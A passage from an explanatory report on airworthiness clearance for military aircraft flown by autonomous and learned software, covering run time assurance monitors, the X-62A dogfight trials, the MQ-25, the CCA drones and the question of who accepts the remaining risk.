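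The escape also changes once the probe is in the coupler, because a violent manoeuvre could damage both aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a separate monitor for situations like this, where the backup has found a safe path but following it immediately would be unsafe.

### When two monitors disagree

An aircraft may need separate monitors for the ground, other aircraft and restricted airspace. If it is about to hit a hill and also about to leave its permitted area, the backups for those two dangers may command turns in opposite directions.

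When two limits conflict, the system can deal with the most urgent danger first, as a human pilot would. Engineers can then test the monitor for each limit separately, but the aircraft might avoid a hill by flying out of its permitted area. They can instead build a single system that looks for a manoeuvre satisfying both limits. The Air Force's work on combining ground and air collision avoidance uses this second approach. Hobbs and colleagues expect it to produce better manoeuvres, but to cost much more and take much longer to develop.

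The ASTM standard requires a component called an arbitrator to choose between conflicting recommendations, but leaves its design to the developer. Nagarajan and colleagues call for more research on the problem. For an official, the order of priorities is partly a decision about which risk to accept. Leaving the permitted area is probably better than hitting a hill if the land beyond is empty, but this is much less clear if there is a town there.

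### Staying safe without doing the job

A receiver that always returned to the pre-contact position would avoid hitting the tanker but never get any fuel. The Navy certifies that an aircraft can safely accomplish its mission, so showing that the software stays within its limits is only part of what the Navy asks for.

Showing that an autonomous jet almost never hits the tanker takes far more evidence than showing that it usually makes contact to refuel. Failing to make contact usually does little harm as long as the jet can reach an airfield, and testers can measure how often it happens in ordinary flights. If the jet makes contact on 29 independent attempts in a row, they can be 95% confident that it succeeds at least 90% of the time in similar conditions. A similar number of flights could not show that it almost never hits the tanker, so officials would rely mainly on analysis and testing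 of the monitor and its backup to support that claim.

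## On what evidence has learned software flown crewed fighters?

Neural networks began flying real fighters in December 2022, when there was no agreed way to certify them. Hobbs and Li wrote in 2023 that the roadmaps for assuring neural networks in aviation dealt mainly with tasks such as perception. They said that criteria for reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to act by trial and error, usually in a simulator, still needed research.

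The fighters could still fly because they were approved for tests, with a qualified pilot on board who could take over. An official approving such a flight mainly has to decide whether the people and limits around the network can keep the aircraft safe when the network makes a mistake. That is much easier than deciding whether the network can fly safely by itself.

### The X-62A's layers of protection

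The first of these fighters was the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School operates at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft, so it is also useful for testing new flight control software. In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, an Air Force account of the trials, Kohler (2024) explains that high risk and a "lack of independent control" had historically kept machine learning out of such roles; the X-62A provides that control.

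The most detailed public description of how this might work comes from a hazard analysis. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, studied a hypothetical test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly the X-62A or a Learjet into formation with a crewed aircraft. The test would have several layers of protection:

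- A filter corrects any command that would bring the jet too close to the other aircraft or take it out of the test area.
- Safety trips disconnect the network and return control to the pilot if the jet exceeds limits on quantities such as g, airspeed and roll rate. These limits are tighter than the aircraft's own, so the pilot has room to recover.
- A safety pilot watches the other aircraft and can take over at any time.
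- The team flies only preplanned scenarios, in daylight and clear weather, above a minimum altitude. The control room can stop the test.

Hobbs and colleagues count the safety pilot as a third run time assurance system, alongside the filter and the trips. They call the pilot "nondeterministic", a word certification engineers usually apply to the network.

### Following one unsafe command

In this analysis, engineers examine how each command that one part of the system sends to another could cause harm. A command might be wrong, missing, too early, too late, or last for the wrong length of time. For example, the network might command a turn towards the lead aircraft. The engineers then describe how each fault could happen and write a requirement to prevent it.

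| Stage | What could go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Its training ignored the safety limits | Penalise unsafe behaviour in training, or train with the filter running |
| Filter | A position report is wrong, so the turn appears safe | Compare reports with recent ones and with what the aircraft can do, and alert the pilot if they are implausible |
| Switch between network and pilot | It passes on the unsafe command from the filter | The safety trips and the safety pilot monitor the flight separately |
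| Safety pilot | The pilot is distracted or has lost sight of the lead aircraft | Keep the lead in sight, and end the test if distracted or out of sight of it for too long |

The third safeguard is weaker than it looks because the trips monitor the jet's own motion, not its distance from other aircraft. A jet flying smoothly towards the lead wouldn't set them off. If the position report is wrong but plausible, only the people on board can prevent a collision, because they can look out of the window. The analysis also relies on the safety pilot to keep the jet out of the lead's turbulent wake, which the filter doesn't account for.

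The last safeguard is weak because distracted pilots may not realise that they are distracted. Hobbs and colleagues therefore want the network to learn habits that help the pilot. Within 500 feet of the lead aircraft, for example, it should stay no higher than the lead, so that the pilot can keep the lead in sight. Training the network partly to be easy to supervise is sensible for a test, but it is of little use once no pilot is supervising.

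These requirements came from early research for a proposed flight, so they don't show what officials required for the actual flights. Public accounts of the later dogfights mention safety trips and safety pilots, but not whether the X-62A also had a collision filter.

### From the simulator to a real opponent

Hobbs and colleagues planned to simulate every scenario before flying it. They would test the filter with both a scripted controller and the network, and could use a simulated lead aircraft before a real one.

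The real trials built up in a similar way. Most were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes how ACE's AI agents, the programs that make the flying decisions, went from simulated dogfights to flying a real F-16 in less than three years. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, agents from ACE and from one of the laboratory's programmes made 12 test flights in the X-62A against simulated opponents in December 2022.

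By September 2023 the X-62A was flying against a real F-16 with a human pilot, DefenseScoop (2024) reports. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to nose-to-nose attacks in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler writes that the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI during the dogfights. In May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, rode in the jet. Copp (2024) reports that it flew at more than 550 miles per hour as it pursued a crewed aircraft. Neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to FlightGlobal.

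In these tests, software that had learned largely in simulation controlled a real fighter through violent manoeuvres close to another aircraft, but the task was narrow. According to a test pilot's paper, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the teams preparing for flight worked with a fixed task, inputs, outputs and training method. The paper also lists real-world sensors and uncooperative opponents among the things the X-62A did not yet include.

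The Air Force has since added a real sensor. In April 2026 an AI agent used an infrared tracker on the X-62A to intercept a crewed T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*. The article doesn't give the number of attempts, so the success rate can't be calculated from it.

### Who approved the changes?

Across the 21 ACE flights between December 2022 and September 2023, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In the December 2022 tests, engineers could replace one agent with another in minutes, or update an agent with data from one flight and fly it again within hours. An official on the laboratory's programme told AFRL that the safety trips were key to making such quick changes without airworthiness problems.

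A few hours is too short for a full engineering review of a new neural network, so the approval probably rested on the limits around the agent. That would let engineers change the agent as long as those limits held. This goes further than the Navy's "green box" clearances, because the software being changed flies the jet.

The public accounts do not name the official who approved the flights or explain how each change was checked. An experimental aircraft like this would normally need a Military Flight Release, which someone in the test organization may well have signed under delegated authority.

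These changes also make the flights weaker evidence about any one agent. Even if the same software had flown all 21 flights without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 13% per flight. The flights are better evidence that the Air Force has found a safe way to test agents it doesn't yet trust.

### Testing the limits on purpose

An agent that behaves well rarely triggers the safeguards, so a smooth flight is weak evidence that they work. In September 2024 the Test Pilot School tested one safeguard directly by asking a human pilot to try to break its limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 test points over five flights of the X-62A. The safeguard, a filter based on control barrier functions, gradually mixes the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre as the jet approaches a limit.

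In one test, the filter had to keep the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb above that range and then dive below it, and the filter prevented both. In another, the pilot pulled hard on the stick, demanding far more than the permitted 4g. The filter never commanded more than 4g, but the jet briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g.

That small overshoot matters because the model behind the filter did not predict it. The model treats the jet as a single point, leaves out wind and simplifies how the aircraft responds to commands. Within the model, keeping the command under 4g keeps the jet under 4g. The real jet did not follow the model exactly, so engineers would have to set the limit a little below the value they need to protect.

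Singletary and colleagues designed the filter to supervise either a person or an AI, but in these tests it supervised only a person. A pilot trying to break a limit tests the filter hard, but a network might fail differently, for example by making rapid, repeated changes that no pilot would make. The obvious next test would be to put a deliberately bad network behind the filter.

### Ordinary F-16s with an autonomy kit

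The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind. Under the VENOM programme, the US Air Force and DARPA have fitted a group of ordinary F-16s with a kit that lets AI agents fly them. DARPA (2026) announced on July 16 that an agent had controlled one of them in flight at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The pilot monitors the agent in flight and uses a switch to change between human and AI control.

Preparation took much longer than swapping agents on the X-62A does. Ground tests and simulation went back to 2024, according to DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026), an Air Force news release. Pilots first flew the modified jets in June 2026 to check that the aircraft still worked properly with the new equipment, and the agent took control in July.

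The kit automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the F-16's core software. This should simplify approval, because engineers can still rely on much of what they already know about the jet. If the agent's commands go through the same flight control computer as the pilot's, the computer's usual limits on g and angle of attack may also still apply. But the kit adds a new connection to the controls, and however well the agent flies, engineers have to show that the kit will always give up control when the pilot flips the switch.

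DARPA's announcement describes the switch but not automatic trips like the X-62A's, and it does not give the number of flights or pilot interventions. The Air Force release begins with a test pilot setting out alone. With nobody in the other seat to manage the test, a solo pilot may have to watch the agent, the instruments and the surrounding airspace at once.

The modified jets will next serve DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which concerns combat beyond visual range. Its manager said in Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* that the plan is to move from single aircraft to several flying together. This will complicate the safety pilots' job. If one pilot takes over, that jet will no longer behave as the agents in the other jets predict, so a takeover that makes one jet safer could disrupt the rest. Brigadier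 General James Valpiani, then a DARPA programme manager, acknowledged in the July announcement that "many hard questions remain" about how far people can trust combat AI.

### The Gripen E

In Sweden, the aircraft maker Saab and the German defence company Helsing have tested an AI agent called Centaur on the Gripen E, a fighter already in production. Saab (2025) announced three flights, the first on May 28, 2025. Centaur flew the jet through manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire. The third flight was against a crewed Gripen D, according to Breaking Defense. The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reports that the team varied the starting distance, speed and angle between the aircraft, and in some scenarios cut off data from outside controllers to test how Centaur performed without it.

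The published accounts don't name the Swedish authority that permitted the flights. They mention the Swedish Defence Materiel Administration (FMV) only as the customer that paid for the project, and a contract to test an agent isn't a finding that the aircraft is safe to fly with it. The accounts do give some of the conditions for the flights. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* reports that a safety pilot was on board to take control if needed, and a Saab executive told The War Zone that the pilot remained the commander of the aircraft. Army Recognition adds that the jet was a production-standard Gripen E flying in Swedish civil airspace.

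By November 2026 Saab had also flown its own agent on the Gripen E. The company says the jet's software architecture let it do this without a dedicated experimental aircraft, according to Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*. Shephard's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reports that Saab expects the technology to reach operational testing or use within months. Saab describes using agents both to advise a pilot and to control the jet. An advisory agent could probably enter service much sooner, because the pilot can ignore bad advice.

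### Can a pilot take over in time?

At long range, a Gripen pilot who dislikes the agent's plan usually has time to think about it and take control. Two fighters 40 miles apart and closing at 1,200 miles per hour take two minutes to meet.

In a dogfight, though, a safety pilot may not have time to avoid a collision. If the 1,200 miles per hour in the X-62A trials was the two jets' closing speed, they would cover the last 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. Suppose they are heading straight for each other and the safety pilot reacts in half a second. Even if the jet could immediately accelerate sideways at 5g, it would move only about 33 feet in the time left, less than its own length of nearly 49 feet. A real jet would move even less, because it needs time to roll and build up g.

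A pilot can't wait until 2,000 feet to see whether the agent will turn away. The jets must be protected earlier, either by flight paths that keep them apart or by a rule to end the engagement as soon as the paths look wrong. At one mile, the pilot would have about three seconds. An automatic monitor could wait longer, but it would need accurate data on the other jet's position.

The agent's flying can also make the pilot less able to help. Hobbs and colleagues consider a case in which the controller stays within its limits but strains the pilot enough to slow their reactions. They require safety pilots to check their own health before the flight and end the test early if they suspect a problem, though this may not help a pilot who is about to lose consciousness.

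### What the safety pilot hides

A good safety pilot makes bad software look safer. Suppose one agent makes a dangerous mistake once every 50 engagements on average and another once every 5,000, and the pilot corrects 99 out of 100 such mistakes. Over 100 engagements, even the worse agent has only about a 2% chance of crashing, so both will probably finish the trial without a crash. Counting takeovers would usually reveal the difference, because the pilot would have to take over from the worse agent about twice and from the better one almost never.

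The services and companies have published little of this information.

| Aircraft | AI-controlled flights | Opponent | Published takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, 2022–23 | 21 in ACE | Simulated, then a crewed F-16 | None in the dogfights; no figure for other flights |
| X-62A, April 2026 | 8 | Crewed T-38 | No figure |
| VENOM F-16, from July 2026 | No figure | Not described | No figure |
| Gripen E with Centaur, 2025 | 3 | Includes a crewed Gripen D | No figure |

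It is good news that the pilots never used the switch to disconnect an agent during the dogfights, but this is hard to interpret without the number of engagements. The safety trips could also have disconnected an agent without anyone touching the switch, and Kohler doesn't say how often that happened, if at all.

Counting takeovers isn't enough to judge an agent either, because pilots differ in how long they wait before intervening. A cautious pilot may interrupt an agent that was about to turn away, while a confident one may let it continue and avoid an accident only by luck. Engineers can partly correct for this by replaying each takeover in a simulator to estimate what the agent would have done next. They can also run an automatic safeguard that records when it would have acted but doesn't intervene. Have Raider, a 2015 test programme on the same aircraft, ran a collision avoidance system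 this way while the safety pilot remained responsible for avoiding the other jet. Comparing the system's records with the pilot's takeovers would show whether it could have replaced the pilot in those situations.

The pilot also does work that isn't counted as a takeover. In the Have Leash plan, people fly the aircraft to and from the test area and between test points, and the pilot takes control whenever other traffic comes close. The network flies only the part that the team has prepared for it. An official clearing the same software for an uncrewed aircraft would also need evidence for the rest of the flight and a replacement for the pilot's eyes when the position data are wrong.

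Costello and colleagues' record of the autonomous Huey's flights is more useful in this respect because it includes many of the pilot's interventions and the reasons for them. For the fighters, the Air Force, DARPA and Saab could publish records of takeovers and automatic trips for each software version without revealing tactics.

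## How are aircraft with nobody on board being cleared?

In the fighter trials, someone on board could always take the controls. Officials clearing large military aircraft to fly with nobody on board have so far relied mostly on behaviour planned in advance and on an operator at a ground station who can change the plan. None of the approvals made public appears to depend on software making good decisions that nobody planned.

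### The X-47B

Costello dates the X-47B's first carrier landing to July 10, 2013. The experimental jet carried preprogrammed responses to emergencies, including a lost link.

The jet needed one of those responses the same day. After two successful landings, it detected a navigation computer fault on its next approach and diverted to Wallops Island, an airfield on the Virginia coast. For a certifying official, the diversion is probably as useful as the landings, because a planned response worked when a real fault occurred near a ship.

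Engineers can check this kind of software fairly easily while the list of emergencies is short, because they can read each rule and test it in a simulator. But faults can occur together. A list of 50 faults contains 1,225 pairs, and somebody has to decide what the jet should do if, for example, the link fails when fuel is low. Most pairs need no special rule, but engineers have to find the ones that do. In a crewed jet, they can leave some of these cases to the pilot.

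The X-47B flew only under interim clearances, including for its aerial refuelling in April 2015. The programme ended that year without a purchase, according to The Maritime Executive's *One Step Forward, One Step Back for U.S. Navy's Next Carrier-Based Drone* (2026), so the Navy never had to decide whether the evidence for those clearances would also justify routine flights.

### The MQ-25's first flights

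Boeing's MQ-25A Stingray, an uncrewed tanker, is the Navy's next attempt to put a large drone on its carriers. Its first flight had to wait for clearance. In December 2025 Boeing said that it and the Navy needed more time to "review and approve the final airworthiness artifacts", as Aviation Today's *First MQ-25 Flight Test Pushed to Early 2026* (2025) reports. The Navy said, in a statement quoted in The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-25 First Flight Delayed to 2026* (2025), that the aircraft would fly once certification was complete and the weather allowed. Although some ground tests were also unfinished, the delay is one of the few public signs that the clearance process can hold back a programme already years late.

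The aircraft began taxiing in January 2026, with people from two Navy test squadrons taking part. One specialises in uncrewed aircraft, according to TWZ's *MQ-25 Stingray Has Begun Taxi Tests (Updated)*. The first flight, on April 25, lasted about two hours.

The Navy and Boeing describe that flight differently. The Navy's *MQ-25A Stingray achieves successful first flight, advancing future of naval aviation* (DVIDS, 2026) reports that Navy and Boeing "air vehicle pilots" controlled the aircraft from a ground station. Boeing's *MQ-25A Stingray cleared for low-rate initial production* (2026) describes an aircraft autonomously carrying out a "predetermined mission plan". Both descriptions can be accurate, because the operators send commands and the aircraft works its own engine and control surfaces to carry them out. By the ASTM definitions this is automatic flight, because people chose the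 plan in advance.

Before the MQ-25A's second flight, Boeing loaded new software that changed the mission computer and the vehicle management system. Heckert (2026) writes in *MQ-25A Stingray completes second test flight* that the software will also support flights over a wider range of conditions. The Navy's experts would normally have had to assess the new software before the aircraft flew again. Boeing reported the second flight on July 10, eleven weeks after the first. The software may not explain the whole gap, but updating an AI agent on the X-62A, which had a safety pilot, took only a few hours.

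By then the Navy had already approved production, on May 19, when the developmental aircraft had flown once (Lobeda, 2026, *Navy’s MQ-25A Stingray secures Milestone C approval*). The production decision is separate from flight clearance but raises the same question of which evidence counts. The Navy had earlier planned to base the decision partly on flights that a Boeing prototype made between 2019 and 2021. The Pentagon's independent test office rejected this plan in DOT&E's *MQ-25 Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)*, because the prototype had a different internal structure, fuel system and communications, and flew with Boeing's ground station instead of the Lockheed Martin one that the fleet will use. An airworthiness engineer would object for much the same reasons. Although the prototype's flights are good evidence that an aircraft of that shape flies well, they provide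 little evidence about the software and links that will control the production aircraft.

### What the MQ-25 still has to do

In late October 2026, the first MQ-25A was still flying from Boeing's site in Illinois and the second was on its way there for final assembly, according to *Boeing Moves Second MQ-25A Stingray Airframe to Illinois for Final Assembly* (Satam, 2026). The Navy does not appear to have published the aircraft's clearance, which is presumably an interim one for test flights.

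The Navy has also tested control from a ship. In October it announced that the carrier USS Ronald Reagan, under way in the Pacific, had connected by satellite to an MQ-25A more than 2,100 miles away and controlled it. The announcement, which Seapower published as *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (2026), places the aircraft at Boeing's facility and doesn't mention a flight. The test is useful evidence that the link and the ship's control station work together, but it provides little evidence about landing on the ship.

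The MQ-25 will next undergo trials at Patuxent River, where it will use a satellite-based landing system and fly in airspace run like a carrier's, according to Shephard's *US Navy’s MQ-25 Stingray approaches carrier-integration tests*. In November, Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* reported preparations for the aircraft's first trip to a carrier.

Refuelling should be the easier part of the MQ-25's job, because the tanker mostly flies steadily while the fighter's pilot steers a probe into the drogue. A person therefore still makes the difficult judgements, whereas the X-47B had to steer its own probe when it took on fuel.

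Landing is harder to clear. During an automatic landing in a crewed jet, a pilot guards the controls. The MQ-25 has no pilot on board, though its operator and people on the deck can order it to go around. At 130 knots the aircraft covers about 220 feet a second. If the operator takes one second to react and the command takes another half a second to arrive, the aircraft travels about 330 feet before it starts to respond. The operator is therefore a weaker safeguard than a pilot in the cockpit, and the landing system itself has to be more reliable.

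The Navy plans to operate 67 MQ-25s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2026). As a rough calculation, if each made 200 carrier landings a year and one landing in 1,000 ended in an accident, the fleet would have about 13 accidents a year. By the 3/n rule, the Navy would need about 3,000 independent landings without an accident just to show that the rate is no worse than one in 1,000. It will have to rely on analysis, simulation and experience with crewed jets that use the same guidance.

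Some of the evidence will come late in the timetable. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* from GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, projects that developmental testing will end in early 2028 and cyber testing in October 2028, more than two years after the first flight. The Navy expects the first aircraft to be operational in February 2029 (Defense One, 2026). Flight tests will continue until the end of that fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service.

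GAO mainly worries that late cyber testing will raise costs. Late testing also matters for safety, because an attacker who could change the aircraft's commands might be able to steer it into the ship. Officials can reduce this risk in test flights over land by limiting where the aircraft goes, but they can't keep it away from people and fuelled jets when it has to land on the ship.

### Separating mission software from the flight controls

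The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters and take orders from people. Their flight-critical software keeps the jet stable and operates the engine and control surfaces, while their mission autonomy software determines how to carry out an order. A government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, defines how the two exchange information, so the Air Force can buy them from different companies.

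Suppose an operator tells the jet to patrol an area. The mission software works out a route and requests a heading of 090 degrees, an altitude of 20,000 feet and a speed of 350 knots. The flight-critical software checks that the jet can safely do this at its current weight, then flies the jet accordingly. If the mission software requests a turn that would overstress the wings, the flight-critical software should reject the request or substitute a gentler turn.

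This separation could save a certifying official a lot of work. If a developer releases two versions of the flight-critical software and ten of the mission software in a year, engineers may need to fully review the flight controls only twice. For each new mission version, they would mainly check that the boundary between the two parts still holds. If one program did everything, any of the 12 changes might affect the flight controls.

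The boundary also has to withstand faults other than commands that are too large. The mission software might stop sending commands, send them late, or alternate between ordering left and right turns ten times a second. It might also use so much computing power that the flight-critical software runs slowly. Engineers can test many of these faults on the ground by sending bad commands, thousands of times if necessary, which is much cheaper than waiting for the faults to happen in flight.

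A command that is within every limit but still dangerous is a harder problem. Flying east at 20,000 feet is safe for the jet unless a crewed fighter is already there. The flight-critical software can reject the command only if it has the fighter's position. Engineers can put a collision monitor on the flight-critical side, as in run time assurance, but that side needs trustworthy data about other aircraft. Otherwise the mission software has to avoid the collision, and officials have to treat it as safety-critical after all. Public accounts of the CCA programme don't appear to explain where these monitors sit, so it is hard to tell how much of the mission software officials can safely leave out of a full review.

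Some evidence suggests that companies can exchange mission software this way. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Uncrewed Fighter Jet Executes Mission Autonomy Test* (2026) reports that in 2025 an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone, switched between two companies' autonomy programs during one flight. But both programs were presumably designed to fly well. An official would learn more about the boundary from a program designed to break it, much as the pilot tried to do in the X-62A's 2024 tests.

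### What "autonomous" meant in the combat drone flights

General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and takes off and lands at the push of a button. In February 2026 it flew with mission software from Collins Aerospace. A person at the ground station switched on the autonomy mode, and an operator then sent the jet commands for more than four hours. General Atomics calls the flight semi-autonomous, which seems fair. The jet carried out instructions, and how much it decided for itself depends on how detailed they were. An instruction to search an area, for example, leaves the software much more to decide than an instruction to fly to a point.

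Anduril's YFQ-44A first flew on October 31, 2025. The company said the jet followed a mission plan and returned to land at the push of a button, with nobody steering it by stick and throttle. That is automatic flight by the ASTM definitions. In February 2026 the jet flew with weapons attached, according to The Maritime Executive.

*Northrop Grumman YFQ-48A Talon Blue First Autonomous Flight* (Comoglio, 2026) describes the YFQ-48A's flight on October 3, 2026, at Mojave, California, as its first fully autonomous one. "Fully autonomous" could mean that the jet followed a loaded route or that it picked its own. A loaded route seems likelier, because test teams usually want a first flight to be as predictable as possible.

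| Flight | What people decided | What the aircraft did | By the ASTM definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-47B, 2013 | The route and every emergency response | Flew approaches, landed and diverted | Automatic |
| MQ-25A, April 2026 | The mission plan and when to carry it out | Managed its engine and flight controls | Automatic |
| YFQ-44A, October 2025 | The mission plan | Flew the plan and landed | Automatic |
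| YFQ-42A, February 2026 | The commands, for over four hours | Turned commands into flight | Mostly automatic, unless the commands left major choices open |
| YFQ-48A, October 2026 | Probably the route | Flew without direct control | Probably automatic |

The operator's job will probably get harder. General Atomics reports that in another 2025 demonstration, an F-22 pilot commanded an MQ-20 from a tablet in the cockpit. The operator in the February test worked from a ground station and didn't have to fly an aircraft of their own. A fighter pilot in combat may go a minute or more without looking at the tablet, so officials shouldn't assume that evidence from ground operators also applies to pilots.

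### The April 2026 crash

On April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt. Ryan reports in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* that General Atomics traced the crash to an autopilot calculation involving the jet's weight and centre of gravity. The fault was in a new high-performance autopilot developed for the prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

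An autopilot needs the jet's weight and centre of gravity to control it properly. The lowest speed at which an aircraft can fly rises with the square root of its weight. To use invented figures, if the jet is 10% heavier than the autopilot's estimate, that speed is about 5% higher, or 136 knots instead of 130. If a 10,000-pound jet's centre of gravity is six inches further back than estimated, its weight produces an extra 5,000 pound-feet of torque tipping the nose up. The same control movement may also turn the nose more sharply than calculated, so the autopilot can overcorrect. Even small errors matter just after take-off, when the jet has little height in which to recover.

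A strange decision by learned software doesn't appear to have caused this crash. Autopilots are among the most familiar software in aviation, and this one was part of the flight controls, which officials have to trust. Separating mission software from the flight controls doesn't protect against a fault in the controls themselves. Run time assurance might not help either, because a backup that steers through the same autopilot or uses the same wrong weight will probably fail too. A useful check would need an independent estimate of the weight, for example from sensors in the landing gear.

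A crew might have noticed before take-off that the numbers looked wrong. On an uncrewed jet, ground staff or another program has to check them.

The type had been flying for about eight months before the crash, so earlier flights either didn't expose the fault or didn't show how serious it was. The jets returned to flight after safety reviews and software changes. Public accounts don't show whether the Air Force also changed the conditions of its approval, for example by limiting the jet's weight or asking for an independent check. Knowing that would help other programmes more than knowing that the company had fixed the fault.

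The jet's weight can also change in flight. In *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, Stassis (2026) reported on December 1, 2026, that a YFQ-42A had fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The missile weighs about 350 pounds, so the autopilot must adjust as soon as the jet releases it, and airworthiness engineers must assess that adjustment.

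### Cargo flights and a British certificate

In February 2024 the trade press reported that the US Air Force had approved autonomous cargo flights by Xwing, a Californian company. Xwing fitted its system to a Cessna Caravan, a small single-engine aircraft, and flew it between military and civil airports during an exercise. Joby Aviation bought Xwing's autonomy business later that year and flew the Caravan in a larger exercise in the Pacific in 2025.

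A safety pilot was on board, so this approval is closer to those for the AI-flown fighters than to one for an empty aircraft. But it shows that a military service will let an autonomous aircraft use ordinary airports when someone can take over. Flying between airports is much easier to specify than landing in a field, because the runways are mapped and people have already checked that they are long enough and clear of trees.

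In 2025 Britain's Military Aviation Authority issued a Military Type Certificate for the Protector, the Royal Air Force's version of the General Atomics MQ-9B, which flies with nobody on board. The certificate approves the design for regular service, whereas the American flights above were tests. It followed a review against detailed design standards for large drones, and the certified design can fly over populated areas.

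The Protector can take off and land automatically, but a qualified crew on the ground flies the mission and remains responsible for it. The British certificate is strong evidence that officials can approve a large uncrewed aircraft for routine use. It sets no precedent for approving one that makes the crew's decisions, because it was granted for an aircraft with a crew in charge.

### Twenty-four months to a first flight

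In September 2026 NAVAIR issued a request for information (RFI) asking companies to propose an autonomous combat drone that can operate from carriers. NAVAIR wants a first flight within 24 months and a cost of about $30 million per aircraft, according to AirPro News' *NAVAIR Issues RFI For Carrier-Based Autonomous Combat Drone* (2026). The request does not commit the Navy to buying anything.

The Navy chose Boeing to build the MQ-25 in 2018, and the first developmental aircraft flew almost eight years later. But the Air Force chose General Atomics for its combat drone in April 2024, and the YFQ-42A flew 16 months later. General Atomics had a head start because it had already flown a related jet, the XQ-67A. A 24-month schedule is therefore realistic for a company that can reuse an existing airframe, engine and flight control system, along with the evidence about them. It would be much harder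 to meet with a new design, because most of the evidence for a first flight has to come from analysis, simulation and ground tests.

A short schedule also affects what officials can reasonably approve. They could clear a flight along a fixed route over an empty range fairly quickly and leave the mission autonomy for later. The YFQ-42A programme did roughly this, with about six months between its first flight and its first flight with mission software. The engineers would still need to agree with the developer on the evidence within the first few months, because late requests for more data would use up the schedule. This can happen even without a 24-month limit, as the MQ-25's wait for its final artifacts shows.

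Carrier operations would need much more. Four prototypes each flying 25 hours a month would log 1,200 hours in the year after the first flight. If none crashed, the 3/n rule would put the loss rate below about one in 400 hours. NAVAIR's middle category for drones has a target of one loss in 10,000 hours. Demonstrating that through flight hours alone would take about 30,000 hours, or 25 years for the four prototypes at the same pace.

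The Navy may be tempted by the low price to accept more losses, which could be sensible over an empty range. But losing a $30 million aircraft would still count as catastrophic under the safety standard's examples, which set the threshold at $10 million. On a carrier, the danger to people also outweighs the loss of the aircraft. A cheap aircraft that hits a crowded deck can kill as many people as an expensive one, so its landing system needs the same evidence.

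## Who is responsible after clearance, and what happens when the software changes?

Every aircraft cleared so far has flown with some risk that engineers couldn't remove, so an official had to accept that risk before the flight. In the United States, a different official often signs the clearance. The acceptance covers only the version of the aircraft that the engineers assessed, which is a problem when the software changes every few weeks.

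### Who accepts the remaining risk

Engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability, using the safety standard's matrix. Air Force slides from NDIA (2014), a defence industry association, quote a Pentagon instruction of November 2013 that matches each rating to an official.

| Risk level | Who accepts it | Part played by the users |
|---|---|---|
| High | The service's acquisition executive | Must formally agree first |
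| Serious | An official at the level of a programme executive officer, who oversees several programmes | Must formally agree first |
| Medium or Low | The programme manager | Take part, but need not formally agree |

The last column follows the wording of MIL-STD-882E, as reproduced in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*. "Users" means a representative of the commands that will operate the aircraft.

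Removing the pilots can change who has to sign off on a risk. In the earlier example of a helicopter with a faulty digital map, the risk was Serious with two pilots on board and High with nobody on board, so the decision would move up from a programme executive to the service's head of acquisition.

The official who signs agrees to expose people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard. According to slides from another NDIA briefing, the acceptance holds only for a given configuration, way of operating and environment. A signature for test landings on an empty range doesn't cover landings among Marines, even if the software is the same.

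An official who signs the clearance also accepts some risk of a crash. If that risk is one crash in 10,000 landings and the fleet makes 5,000, there is a 39% chance of at least one crash even if the risk estimate is correct. After a single crash, investigators can't tell from the numbers whether the fleet was unlucky or the estimate was wrong.

Under MIL-STD-882E, somebody must accept the risk again if accident reports or other data show that it is higher or lower than people thought. Suppose engineers estimate one fatal crash in 10,000 flight hours, which counts as Remote and makes the risk Serious. The fleet then has two fatal crashes in its first 1,500 hours. If the estimate were right, the chance of two or more crashes in that time would be only about 1%. The observed rate counts as Occasional, so the risk becomes High and the acquisition executive has to decide whether to accept it.

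### Who answers for a crash?

In a crewed aircraft, the pilot in command is responsible for the flight. Even if investigators conclude that an engine failed and the pilot did everything right, they can still examine the decisions of someone who was aboard and had the authority to turn back.

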